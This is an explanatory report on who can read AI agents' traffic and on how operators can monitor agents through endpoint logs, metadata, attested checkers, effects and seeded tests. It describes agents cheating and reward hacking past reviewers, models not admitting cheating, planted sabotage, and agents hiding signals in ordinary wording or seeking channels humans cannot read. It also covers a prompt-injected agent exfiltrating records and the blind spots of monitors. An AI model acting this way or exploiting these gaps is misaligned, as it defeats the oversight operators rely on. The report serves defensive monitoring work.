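### One task, hop by hop

In the earlier example, a manufacturer's agent pays its suppliers. A clerk gives the agent an invoice. The agent program runs on the manufacturer's servers, but the AI model that decides what to do runs on the servers of the AI company that developed it. The agent sends the invoice to the model, looks up the order in an accounting program that another firm runs, and writes to the supplier's agent because the amounts differ. Transport encryption protects every connection. The table shows whose machines hold the text in readable form.

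| Hop | Clerk (user) | Manufacturer (operator) | AI company (developer) | Accounting firm (tool provider) | Supplier | Network carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Agent consults the model | If shown | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Agent looks up the order | If shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Agent writes to the supplier's agent | If shown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
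| 5. Agent reports the result to the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The AI company's machines hold the text of the messages in hops 3 and 4, even though the company doesn't deliver them. The company's model writes each message before the agent sends it, and the agent passes the reply back to the model so that the model can choose the next step.

The carrier gets only metadata at every hop, while the companies at either end can read the text. An operator may therefore be able to read an agent's traffic even when it is encrypted. A "Yes" in the table doesn't mean that anyone looks at the text or keeps it.

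More companies may have access than the table shows. The supplier's agent may run on a model from a second AI company, which would then also receive hop 4. Some AI companies also use a contractor to decrypt incoming traffic. OpenAI's developer documentation names Cloudflare as the contractor for requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe.

Consumer agents can involve fewer parties. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI both develops and operates these agents, and the companies behind the apps are the tool providers.

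### How MCP and A2A carry messages

Agents often use two public standards for hops 3 and 4. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in November 2024. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, in April 2025.

Under MCP, a program called a server lists what a tool can do, and a client in the agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model calls a function to look up an order, the client sends the server a short structured message with the function's name and the order number, and the server returns the result. If both programs run on the same machine, the messages need not cross a network. Otherwise they normally travel over an encrypted web connection. MCP adds no end-to-end encryption, so whoever runs the client or the server can read and record the messages.

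The manufacturer can therefore keep a log at its own client. It can also send all tool calls through a gateway, a server that decrypts, copies and forwards each message. But it can't do either if the AI company makes the call on its behalf. OpenAI's service, for example, can contact a tool's MCP server from OpenAI's machines. The manufacturer then has only what OpenAI includes in its reply. OpenAI notes that the data sent to the tool falls under the tool provider's retention policy.

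Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its abilities and address. The manufacturer's agent sends a message to that address. The supplier's agent can then open a task, report its progress and return a result. Both firms can log these messages, but A2A's designers intended agents from different firms to work together without revealing their memory, reasoning or tools. The manufacturer's log might record that the supplier's agent accepted a lower price, but not why it did so or which other agents it consulted.

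Neither protocol prevents two agents from encrypting the text inside a message themselves. A gateway would then record only unreadable text. The manufacturer could still find the original text or the key on the server where its own agent runs, if it had recorded what the agent did there.

### Contracts that leave no record

An AI company may be able to read a request when it arrives but not later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include customers' requests and the model's replies. Business customers who qualify for "zero data retention" can have OpenAI leave this content out of the logs.

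OpenAI still stores some data from customers with zero retention. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material, so that staff can review them. Some features store files or conversations until the customer deletes them. Caches on the graphics chips can also hold encrypted data for up to 24 hours.

Under such a contract, the manufacturer can still keep a complete log, but the developer cannot review past requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems still check each request, but separately, and some serious misuse becomes visible only across several requests. A request about a piece of network software, for example, may look like routine research until someone reads it alongside the ten before it.

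The largest developers disagree about whether to offer these contracts for their strongest models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and four earlier models as requiring 30-day retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Its policies for such models apply on every platform, including other companies' clouds.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's approach with the one OpenAI took in August 2026. Under OpenAI's new system, the customer stores the content and software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but don't see the text. OpenAI's documentation now lists the system as an option. However, the company reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for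 particular models, and in some of these cases its staff may read content the software has flagged.

### Models and tools on other people's machines

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. If the manufacturer ran such a model on its own servers, every "Yes" in the developer's column would become "No", and the developer wouldn't even have metadata. The manufacturer could read everything. If its employees ran the model on their own laptops, though, the manufacturer might not know that they were using AI.

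The operator also cannot see what happens inside a tool or another firm. It sees only the request and the answer. The accounting firm may store the request, pass it to a subcontractor or run an AI model of its own. Zero-retention contracts don't cover this. Anthropic warns that its terms don't extend to third-party websites, tools and integrations, so a manufacturer with a strict contract at hop 2 could be sending the same invoice at hop 3 to a company that keeps it for years. Encryption isn't the cause, so removing it wouldn't let the operator see any more.

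### How Incognito Chat works

In all of these cases, whoever runs the model could read the text as it passes through. A trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated zone in a server, is designed to stop even the server's owner from reading what the server processes there.

Meta announced the most prominent example, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises users of WhatsApp and the Meta AI app conversations that "not even Meta" can read. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that Meta's launch page still described the feature as rolling out over the coming months.

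Ordinary end-to-end encryption can't stop a chatbot's provider from reading conversations when the provider is one of the ends. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that this is often the case. Someone who writes to Meta AI is writing to Meta, and the model needs too much computing power to run on a phone. Meta therefore put the other end of the encrypted connection inside a trusted execution environment in its own data centre.

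Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the system behind the feature. A request passes through it in six steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. It removes the address and forwards the request to Meta, which chooses a server without knowing who the user is. This makes it hard for a rogue employee to steer one person's chats to a compromised machine.
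3. The server proves which program it is running. This is remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware that lets a distant party check the program. The phone supplies a random number. A security processor in the server's AMD chip then signs a report that covers this number, a fingerprint of the software, and a fingerprint of a new public key from the protected zone. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the software is on a public log that Cloudflare maintains. If a check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
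4. The phone and the protected zone agree on a temporary key that nobody else holds, and the phone uses it to encrypt the question.
5. The protected zone decrypts the question, runs the model and any safety checks, and encrypts the answer for the phone.
6. The protected zone discards the conversation. It has no permanent storage, so the phone must send the earlier messages again with each new question.

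During step 5, the AMD processor encrypts its working memory with keys that it never shares with the rest of the server. An administrator who copied that memory would get gibberish. Nvidia graphics chips, which do the heavy computation, shut off the debugging connections that someone could otherwise use to look inside.

Some information leaves the protected zone. If a question requires current information, the model writes a web search query, which travels in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta doesn't associate the query with the user's identity. It limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, and users can see the queries or turn off web search. But a few searches about a rare illness and a small town could reveal a lot about a conversation. Depending on the feature, later messages may bypass the relay, which can reveal the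 user's IP address to Meta.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws in the underlying system before launching it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity, from 12 weeks of work.

One of the serious flaws involved settings that the server loaded after the hardware had fingerprinted the software. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a malicious insider at Meta could have used these settings to run a program that copied every message. The fingerprint wouldn't have changed, so phones would have kept trusting the server.

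Another flaw was that nothing tied a signed report to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into a protected zone once and stole its keys and signed report could have reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by adding the random number in step 3. Before launch, Meta completely fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, which were minor.

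A second firm, NCC Group (2025), examined a service that summarises WhatsApp messages and runs on the same system. Christakis and Swire report that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the assessment and confirmed from the source code that the service retains no messages. NCC Group also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together.

The audits are good evidence that the protection is more than a marketing claim. But both firms reported in August 2025, nine months before Meta announced Incognito Chat, and Meta usually releases a new version of the base software every week. Users therefore rely on the public log for assurance about later versions.

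The log makes it difficult for Meta to secretly give one user a different program, but someone still has to inspect the program to establish that it is harmless. Meta offers the program files to eligible researchers, though Trail of Bits found that outsiders would still struggle to rebuild all of the software and confirm that it matches. Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Since these influence what goes into a search query, researchers can't fully check how well Meta limits the information that leaves.

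### What users still have to trust

Users must trust the chip makers. Meta's threat model excludes attacks that require collusion with its hardware suppliers. The chips are also vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a processor and its memory. Meta acknowledges that the links between its Nvidia chips are unencrypted, and relies partly on the links' speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment to protect them.

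The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, says someone might force Meta to extract a signing key from one of its own servers. Any computer with that key could pose as a genuine protected zone, and WhatsApp would send it readable messages. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines, which should help block a key stolen from an unrelated AMD server but would be little help in the ACLU's scenario, where the key would come from a machine on the list. The phone's checks also run inside an app that Meta writes and updates.

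These risks make the system weaker than end-to-end encryption between two phones. Christakis and Swire call it the closest equivalent available for a service that must compute on a server. It is much stronger than an operator's promise not to read the data, because an insider who wanted to read it would have to defeat the hardware or find a software flaw like those in the audit.

Meta develops and operates the AI and owns the data centre, yet its staff have no ordinary way to read the conversations. Users can keep a record through an optional WhatsApp report, which stores their requests, the answers and the attestation details on their phone. An investigator would have to start with that phone, much as Dutch police start with a seized phone when a wiretap yields nothing.

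An operator may still be able to read the work of an agent inside a trusted execution environment. The manufacturer could rent such an environment from a cloud company and run its payment agent there. The cloud company would be unable to read the agent's work, but the manufacturer could receive a complete log if it designed the program to send one.

### Which companies have followed

Apple had a similar service before Meta. It announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. Apple lists every production version of the software in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers that match the log. It has also released a test environment where researchers can examine the software. Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, initially for features on its Pixel phones. Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of Signal, has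 built a chatbot called Confer that runs in a trusted execution environment.

OpenAI has considered something similar for ChatGPT. In August 2025, Axios reported that the company was weighing encryption for temporary chats while a court order forced it to keep chats that users had deleted. Later that year, a court required OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against it. OpenAI responded that its long-term plans included "client-side encryption" that would make chats inaccessible even to the company.

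It isn't clear what OpenAI meant by this. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* takes it to mean processing inside a trusted execution environment. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) notes that it might only mean encrypting the stored history after OpenAI's servers have processed the messages in readable form. OpenAI does not appear to have launched such a feature for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In its 2026 announcement about zero retention, OpenAI promises that staff can't see business customers' content, but doesn't mention any attestation customers could check.

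Anthropic has moved in the other direction by requiring records for its strongest models. So far, most of the large companies that offer sealed AI processing to consumers also make phones or messaging apps. Sealing a chatbot would make some popular features harder to provide. Axios gives the example of ChatGPT's long-term memory, which requires OpenAI to keep access to what users have said.

### Moltbook and the call for private agent channels

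In early 2026, some people feared that AI agents would create channels humans couldn't read. In late January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched Moltbook, a discussion site meant for agents to post on and humans only to observe. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of posts that proposed end-to-end encrypted spaces where neither the site nor any human could read what agents wrote. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew attention to the discussions about speaking privately and called the site the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently.

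The posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, traced two of the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication to accounts whose human owners were marketing AI messaging apps. He could not find the third post on the site. People can also tell their agents what to write, so even a post that a model generated may have been its owner's idea.

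The security firm Wiz then discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to the internet. Wiz found about 1.5 million registered agents but only some 17,000 human owners. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Anyone who found the flaw could have edited posts, taken over an agent's account, or read the private messages between agents, which the site had stored without encryption. Some messages contained keys that work like passwords for other services. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

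The site, and for a time strangers, could therefore read the agents' supposedly private channel. Real end-to-end encryption between agents is technically easy, since free software for it has existed for decades. But each agent would still run on a machine that some person or company controls, and its messages would be encrypted and decrypted on that machine. The operator would be unable to read them only if it kept no record there.

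### Text that is readable but not understandable

An operator with a complete record of what two agents wrote to each other may still misunderstand it. The agents might use an abbreviation whose meaning depends on earlier exchanges, or hide a signal in the wording of an ordinary sentence. An operator who sees an encrypted message knows that there is something they can't read, but a hidden signal can look like a routine remark about an invoice.

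## Ways to monitor an AI system without reading its channel

An operator who can't read a channel, or can't trust the text in it, needs evidence from somewhere else, much as Dutch detectives turned to seized phones and tower records. Suppose the manufacturer also has an agent that answers customers' emails. One email contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it. At 11 p.m. it copies 5,000 customer records from the database into a file of about 2 MB and sends the file to an outside address over an encrypted link. The table shows what four monitoring methods would record.

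| Method | What it would record | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recording at the endpoint | The email, the database request, the records and the command that sent them | Who was behind the outside address |
| Metadata | 2 MB sent at 11 p.m. to an address the agent had never contacted | What the file contained |
| Check inside a trusted execution environment | A verdict, such as "possible data theft, high severity" | Whose records the agent sent |
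| Watching effects | 5,000 reads in the database's log and, perhaps weeks later, complaints from customers about fraud | How the records left the company |

### Recording at the endpoint

A recorder on the operator's machine can copy a message before the machine encrypts it. The simplest recorder is the agent's own software, which can log every message and tool call. But if the agent writes and runs a script, the log may contain only the command that started it, not the files the script opened or the addresses it contacted.

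A recorder in the operating system can fill this gap. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes one for Linux. Programs usually encrypt their text with a standard library, and AgentLoupe copies outgoing text before the library encrypts it and replies after the library decrypts them. It also records which programs the agent starts, which files it writes and which connections it opens. AgentLoupe numbers each exchange with the model and attaches that number to the actions that follow, so an investigator could trace the 11 p.m. upload to the email that caused it. The machine's administrator can install the recorder without changing the agent or asking its maker for help.

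Bao and colleagues timed a coding agent on three jobs, with and without the recorder. With it on, the agent took 4.5% longer to study a collection of code, 8.0% longer to write a program and 7.7% longer to compile one. These delays are probably small enough for an operator to leave such a recorder running, though the figures are averages of five runs on a single machine. The researchers have not measured how often the recorder links an action to the wrong message or misses a link.

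A gateway can also do the recording, by decrypting and copying each message before forwarding it. The operator must first configure the agent's machine to accept the gateway as a stand-in for the real destination. One gateway can then cover hundreds of agents, but only if their traffic passes through it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that most agents let users change the route to the model with a single setting. A gateway also can't decrypt a conversation with a sealed service like Incognito Chat.

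The operator can use the same position to stop an action as well as record it. OpenAI's consumer agents, for instance, go through what OpenAI calls "a separate check" before they act. Such a check could hold the upload in the example until a person approved it.

These methods cover only machines and connections that the operator controls. *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* (Shapira, 2026) describes agents that pass customer data to one another across services such as Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive. Each service may log its own part, but no log covers the whole exchange. Shapira co-founded a company that sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his description matches the earlier payment example, in which the manufacturer's log ended at the supplier's agent.

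Endpoint recording reduces privacy more than the other three methods. The log contains customers' messages, employees' questions and sometimes passwords. In the example, it would also contain a second copy of the 5,000 stolen records. An operator can mask names and account numbers and delete old entries, but anyone who breaks into the log gets whatever remains. Abelson and colleagues made a similar objection to lawful-access keys.

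### What metadata can reveal

An operator can monitor an agent by metadata, recording which program contacted which address, when, and how much it sent. Software compares these records with the agent's usual behaviour and raises an alarm about anything unusual, such as a new address or a much larger upload than normal. The operator can collect all of this data from its own machines and network, without help from the developer or the tool providers.

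The operator must first know which programs are agents, and employees often install them without asking. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programs. Canale and Soulis tested detection methods on 12 simple agents and on "behavioural twins", which were the same programs connected to services that didn't use AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

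That detector can also miss agents. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so an address alone may not identify the provider, and Windows stores the name that belonged to a connection for only one to five minutes. The detector runs once an hour, and in the tests a scan had only about a one-in-three chance of finding an agent that worked intermittently. The tests used one workstation, so they are better evidence of what kinds of agent the detector can miss than of how many it would miss in a real company.

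The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal the subject of a conversation as well as which service a program contacted. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each piece or the pauses between them. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured how much these patterns reveal. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models whether money laundering was legal, in 100 different phrasings, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the encrypted traffic.

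For 17 of the 28 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The projection is fragile because, judging by the published figures, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among them would have raised the projected share of flagged conversations that were innocent from zero to more than 95%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the results conservatively. Still, the software recognised the topic well on most of the models, so the traffic carries information about what people are discussing.

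After the researchers warned the providers, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding filler of random length to each piece. In a test on one model, the filler lowered the software's score on a standard measure of accuracy from 97.5% to 92.9%. Such fixes protect users from anyone else who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi. They also leave less information for an operator who relies on metadata.

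Agents leave richer traffic patterns than chatbots because they switch between the model and their tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that different agents have recognisable signatures in the volume and timing of their traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. Software identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic between the agents and their model with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But it chose only among kinds of task it had been trained on, and a real agent might be doing something else.

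Knowing the kind of task doesn't tell an operator whether it is harmful. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods of traffic analysis on 209 agent runs, 20 of them malicious. Every method was more than 90% accurate, but calling every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. One of the better ones caught 17 of the 20, with two false alarms.

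The results depended on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly every attack on a website but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to get around the limits of a restricted environment. A plausible reason is that website attacks involve many unusual requests, while the other runs looked like ordinary programming on the network. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few malicious runs.

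Li and colleagues hid the addresses from the software so that it couldn't use them as a shortcut. An operator has no reason to do this, and in the customer-records example the unfamiliar address is probably the best clue. But the clue would disappear if the thief had an account with a cloud storage company that the agent already used. The size of the upload would not be a useful clue either if the agent regularly sent large files. As Shapira notes, agents normally retrieve a lot of data in quick succession, so a hijacked one may not look unusual.

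Metadata reveals less about people than a full log, but an employer who studied employees' chatbot traffic might still learn that one of them was asking about an illness. Canale and Soulis built their detector to work without reading content and to notify users when it finds an agent. Users must acknowledge the notice, so they at least know about the monitoring.

### Checks inside a trusted execution environment

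Sometimes the organisation that wants to monitor a conversation has agreed not to read it, as with Incognito Chat and OpenAI's zero-retention contracts. A safety checker can run inside a trusted execution environment and read the text there. It examines each message or tool call, using fixed rules or another AI model, and releases only a limited result. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for OpenAI at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Tetali argued that such technology can improve both safety and privacy.

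Existing systems differ in how much information they release. In Meta's system, according to Christakis and Swire, classifiers that run beside the model can make it refuse a request, and the system can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards. The system releases nothing to Meta, including what the user asked and what the classifiers decided. These checks may prevent harm, but Meta can't use them to measure how much misuse there is.

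*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google studies recordings from people who have opted in, using a system that releases counts. An AI model in a trusted execution environment sorts the transcripts by topic, and the system adds random noise to the totals before Google receives them. The noise limits how much any one person can affect the result. At the setting Google used, adding one person's data makes any particular result at most about 2.7 times as likely. An operator could learn from such counts that suspicious uploads had doubled in a month, but the noise is designed to hide a single theft.

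OpenAI's system for zero-retention customers, Private Safety Processing, releases more information. It sends the category and severity to OpenAI and the full alert to the customer. In the example, the manufacturer could investigate the upload, while OpenAI would know only that one of its customers might have a data theft. The system began to roll out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

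OpenAI's staff can't look at the conversation to see whether an alert is mistaken unless the customer shares it. Only a customer with an innocent explanation has a reason to do so. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of these systems.

### Why the checker's code needs attestation

Anyone who receives only verdicts needs to know that the right checker produced them. If someone replaced it with a program that always answered "no problem", an outside auditor couldn't tell from the answers. Users also worry that the checker might send out their text along with the verdict. Remote attestation helps with both problems. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, and anyone with the published code can compute the expected fingerprint and compare the two.

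In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source checker in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud and made agents' messages pass through it. Users could request a signed statement covering the checker's code and the reply they received. When the researchers changed a line of the checker, the code's fingerprint failed to match in all ten attempts. When they altered a reply after the hardware signed the statement, verification failed in all 100 attempts. The agent's instructions stayed private.

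The fingerprint must also cover the checker's settings. Suppose the checker flags any upload of more than 1,000 customer records. If that limit is kept in a separate file, someone could raise it to a million and so disable the checker without changing its code. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute fellowship, Gloria Z (2026) writes that gaps like this are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. Trail of Bits found one in WhatsApp's system before launch. Gloria Z also warns that a fingerprint taken at launch may not reflect later changes, and says auditors should stop trusting machines that run old versions with known flaws.

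Even a perfect attestation proves only that the checker ran. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a checker called Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. Publishing the code also lets a dishonest developer look for messages the checker misses.

Attestation covers only the virtual machine that supplies it, so the owner of a server could start a second virtual machine with no checker, as Gloria Z points out. The essay is about international treaties on AI, where the amount of hidden computing matters. By its rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips could perform about 10^24 operations in 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in the institute's proposed treaty. For a company with one email agent, the equivalent risk is that someone runs a copy of the agent outside the protected environment. The auditor would then need metadata or other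 evidence to find it.

This method needs the most cooperation. The chip maker must provide trustworthy hardware, and whoever runs the system must publish the checker and let outsiders verify it. It can also slow the agent down. Jin and colleagues measured an average delay of 34%, and their server cost about 18 times as much per hour as one that could have run the agent unprotected.

Running the AI model itself in such an environment can have a much smaller effect on speed. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, found that it reduced the number of questions a small model could answer per second by 22%, but changed the number by only 0.3% for a model about ten times larger. A large model spends more of its time calculating, so the encrypted transfers between chips matter less. Each chat also began with a delay of two to six seconds while the user's computer checked the attestation.

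### Watching effects

An operator can also ignore the channel and check what the agent did. Databases, banks, email systems and file servers keep their own records, which the operator can compare with what the agent was supposed to do. A payment without a matching order is suspicious, as are 5,000 database reads on a night when the agent answered only twelve emails. This comparison works equally well for messages the operator can't decrypt and for signals hidden in ordinary-looking text, provided the agent eventually does something that another system records.

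The best records are those the agent can't edit. A payment agent might wrongly report that it had paid the right supplier, but the bank's statement would show where the money went. The operator therefore needs cooperation from the bank and other companies whose systems the agent uses.

Tracing an effect back to its cause can be difficult. In an attack that Bao and colleagues staged, someone asks an agent to set up a task that runs every hour. After the agent has shut down, the operating system's scheduler starts the task, which connects to the attacker's computer. *AgentSight* (2025) describes an earlier recorder that follows only the programs an agent starts, so that recorder would not link the connection to the agent. The newer recorder, AgentLoupe, had attached the original conversation's number to the task's file, and recovered the link when the scheduler opened the file. To explain what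 had happened, the operator would need a recording from the endpoint as well as evidence of the connection.

Data theft is one of the harder harms to notice this way, because copying a record leaves the original unchanged. If the database logs changes but not reads, the first sign may be a scam call to a customer about a recent order. The manufacturer could add a few fictitious customers to the database, with email addresses it uses nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would suggest that someone had the list, though not that the agent had leaked it.

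Complaints can reveal harms that no software was set up to detect, but they often come late because the person affected has to notice the harm and work out which company to contact. The delay matters less for a wrong payment, which a bank may be able to recall the next morning, than for a copied customer list, which nobody can recall. An operator who monitors an agent by its effects should therefore limit the irreversible actions it can take, for example by requiring a person's approval for large exports of data.

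Monitoring an AI system's effects usually intrudes little on privacy, because the operator doesn't need to read conversations and people who complain can choose what to disclose. But a detailed database log also records which customers each employee looked up.

### Using one method to trigger another

An operator could reduce the privacy lost to a full log by keeping it locked until another method raised an alarm. In the example, the manufacturer would record everything at the endpoint but encrypt the log so that two managers had to unlock it together. The unfamiliar address at 11 p.m. would justify opening the entries for that evening. The managers would find the email and the list of affected customers without reading the agent's other conversations. If the thief had used a familiar address and the upload had raised no alarm, the evidence would still be in the log, but nobody would have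 a reason to open it until a customer complained.

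## How to measure what AI monitoring misses

An operator's alert statistics leave out any theft that triggers no alert. The easiest of these statistics to calculate, the share of alerts that turn out to be real, is the AI counterpart of the conviction rate. Both can stay high while most of the harm goes undetected.

A more useful measure is the detection rate, the share of all harmful events that monitoring catches. In this invented example, the manufacturer's agents cause 100 harmful events in a year.

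| | Harmful events | Alerts | Confirmed as real | Share of alerts confirmed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the messages | 100 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% |
| Monitor has only metadata | 100 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19% |

Someone who looked only at the alerts would see the same 95% in both rows, even though losing the text had cut the detection rate by two-thirds. An operator can easily create this situation by accident, because staff tired of false alarms may set the monitor to send an alert only when the evidence is strong, much as prosecutors charge only the cases they expect to win.

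*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that reach an answer without doing the work. The researchers reviewed all 63 of its accusations against two models by hand, and every one was correct. The detector therefore rarely accused those models wrongly, but this check could not reveal cheating it had missed. To test for misses, the researchers planted 38 unearned answers in runs that the detector had cleared, and it caught 36 of them.

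To measure what monitoring misses, an operator can plant harmless imitations of a harmful event, run the same agent thousands of times, and put old logs through a new monitor. Police mostly can't run tests like these, because they can't commit 300 burglaries to see how many they solve.

The operator must also count events where no monitor runs. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about the companies' monitors, including that they cover every internal use of the company's AI and that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue. The detection rate depends on both. If a fifth of harmful events happen outside the monitored channels, a monitor that catches 95% of the rest detects only 76% of all harmful events.

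### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a harmful event planted to see whether monitoring catches it. In the earlier example of the stolen customer records, the manufacturer could have its email agent copy a file of fictitious customers to an outside address that the manufacturer owns. It would repeat this with different files, times and addresses, and count the misses.

A monitor that catches every event in a test may still miss some events. If it misses a share *m* of such events, its chance of catching all *n* in the test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. If the monitor catches all *n*, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

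If a monitor catches every event in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. A monitor that missed 1% of events would get a perfect score only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. With 30 trials and no misses, the limit would be about 10%, and showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 trials with no misses. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

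The number of trials matters just as much when there are misses. The detector that missed 2 of 38 planted answers had a miss rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 17%. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar rate from a much larger test. Researchers allowed AI agents to cheat for a high score, and a panel reviewed only the work the agents submitted. Agents cheated in 505 runs, and the panel cleared 33 of them. That is a miss rate of 6.5%, with a narrower 95% interval from 4.7% to 9.0%.

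These results apply only to events like the ones in the test. The review panel, for example, missed no cheating in three kinds of task but missed some in the others. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports much worse detection of 33 acts of sabotage planted in records of AI research. Human auditors with AI assistance scored 22% for identifying them, and the best AI model mentioned, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 37%, with half credit for partial answers. An operator also learns little from planting the same theft 300 times, because a monitor that catches it once will probably catch it every time.

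Real events that people have found by hand can be used instead of planted ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that AISI estimated the monitor's miss rate by running it on cheating that staff had already identified. AISI still describes its counts as lower bounds. This caution seems right, because the cases people find are probably easier to detect than average, so the estimate would understate the miss rate. Asking the models whether they had cheated was no substitute, because they did not reliably admit it.

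### The price of losing the text

An operator can run the same seeded tests twice, once with the monitor reading the messages and once with it limited to metadata. The operator should first adjust both versions to raise the same number of false alarms on ordinary traffic, because otherwise one could catch more simply by flagging more.

Suppose the monitor catches 291 of 300 planted events with the text and 210 without it. Losing the text lowers the detection rate from 97% to 70%, a drop of 27 percentage points. If the monitor catches 85 events only with the text and four only without it, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 22 to 32 points. The same events appear in both conditions, whereas the Dutch court study had to compare defendants who had committed different kinds of crime.

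The operator can repeat the comparison for each kind of harm. It might find that unreadable messages lower detection by 27 points for data theft but only two for wrong payments, because most of those show up in the bank's records anyway. It could then allow encryption on the payment channel and permit access to the customer database only through a readable channel.

Giving a monitor more text to read doesn't always help it detect violations. In a letter to the British prime minister in November 2026, AISI described a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, as a monitor of another model. According to the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it couldn't read the other model's written reasoning and 51% when it could. An operator that assumed the reasoning could only help would have overestimated how many violations the monitor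 caught.

### Two monitors and their overlap

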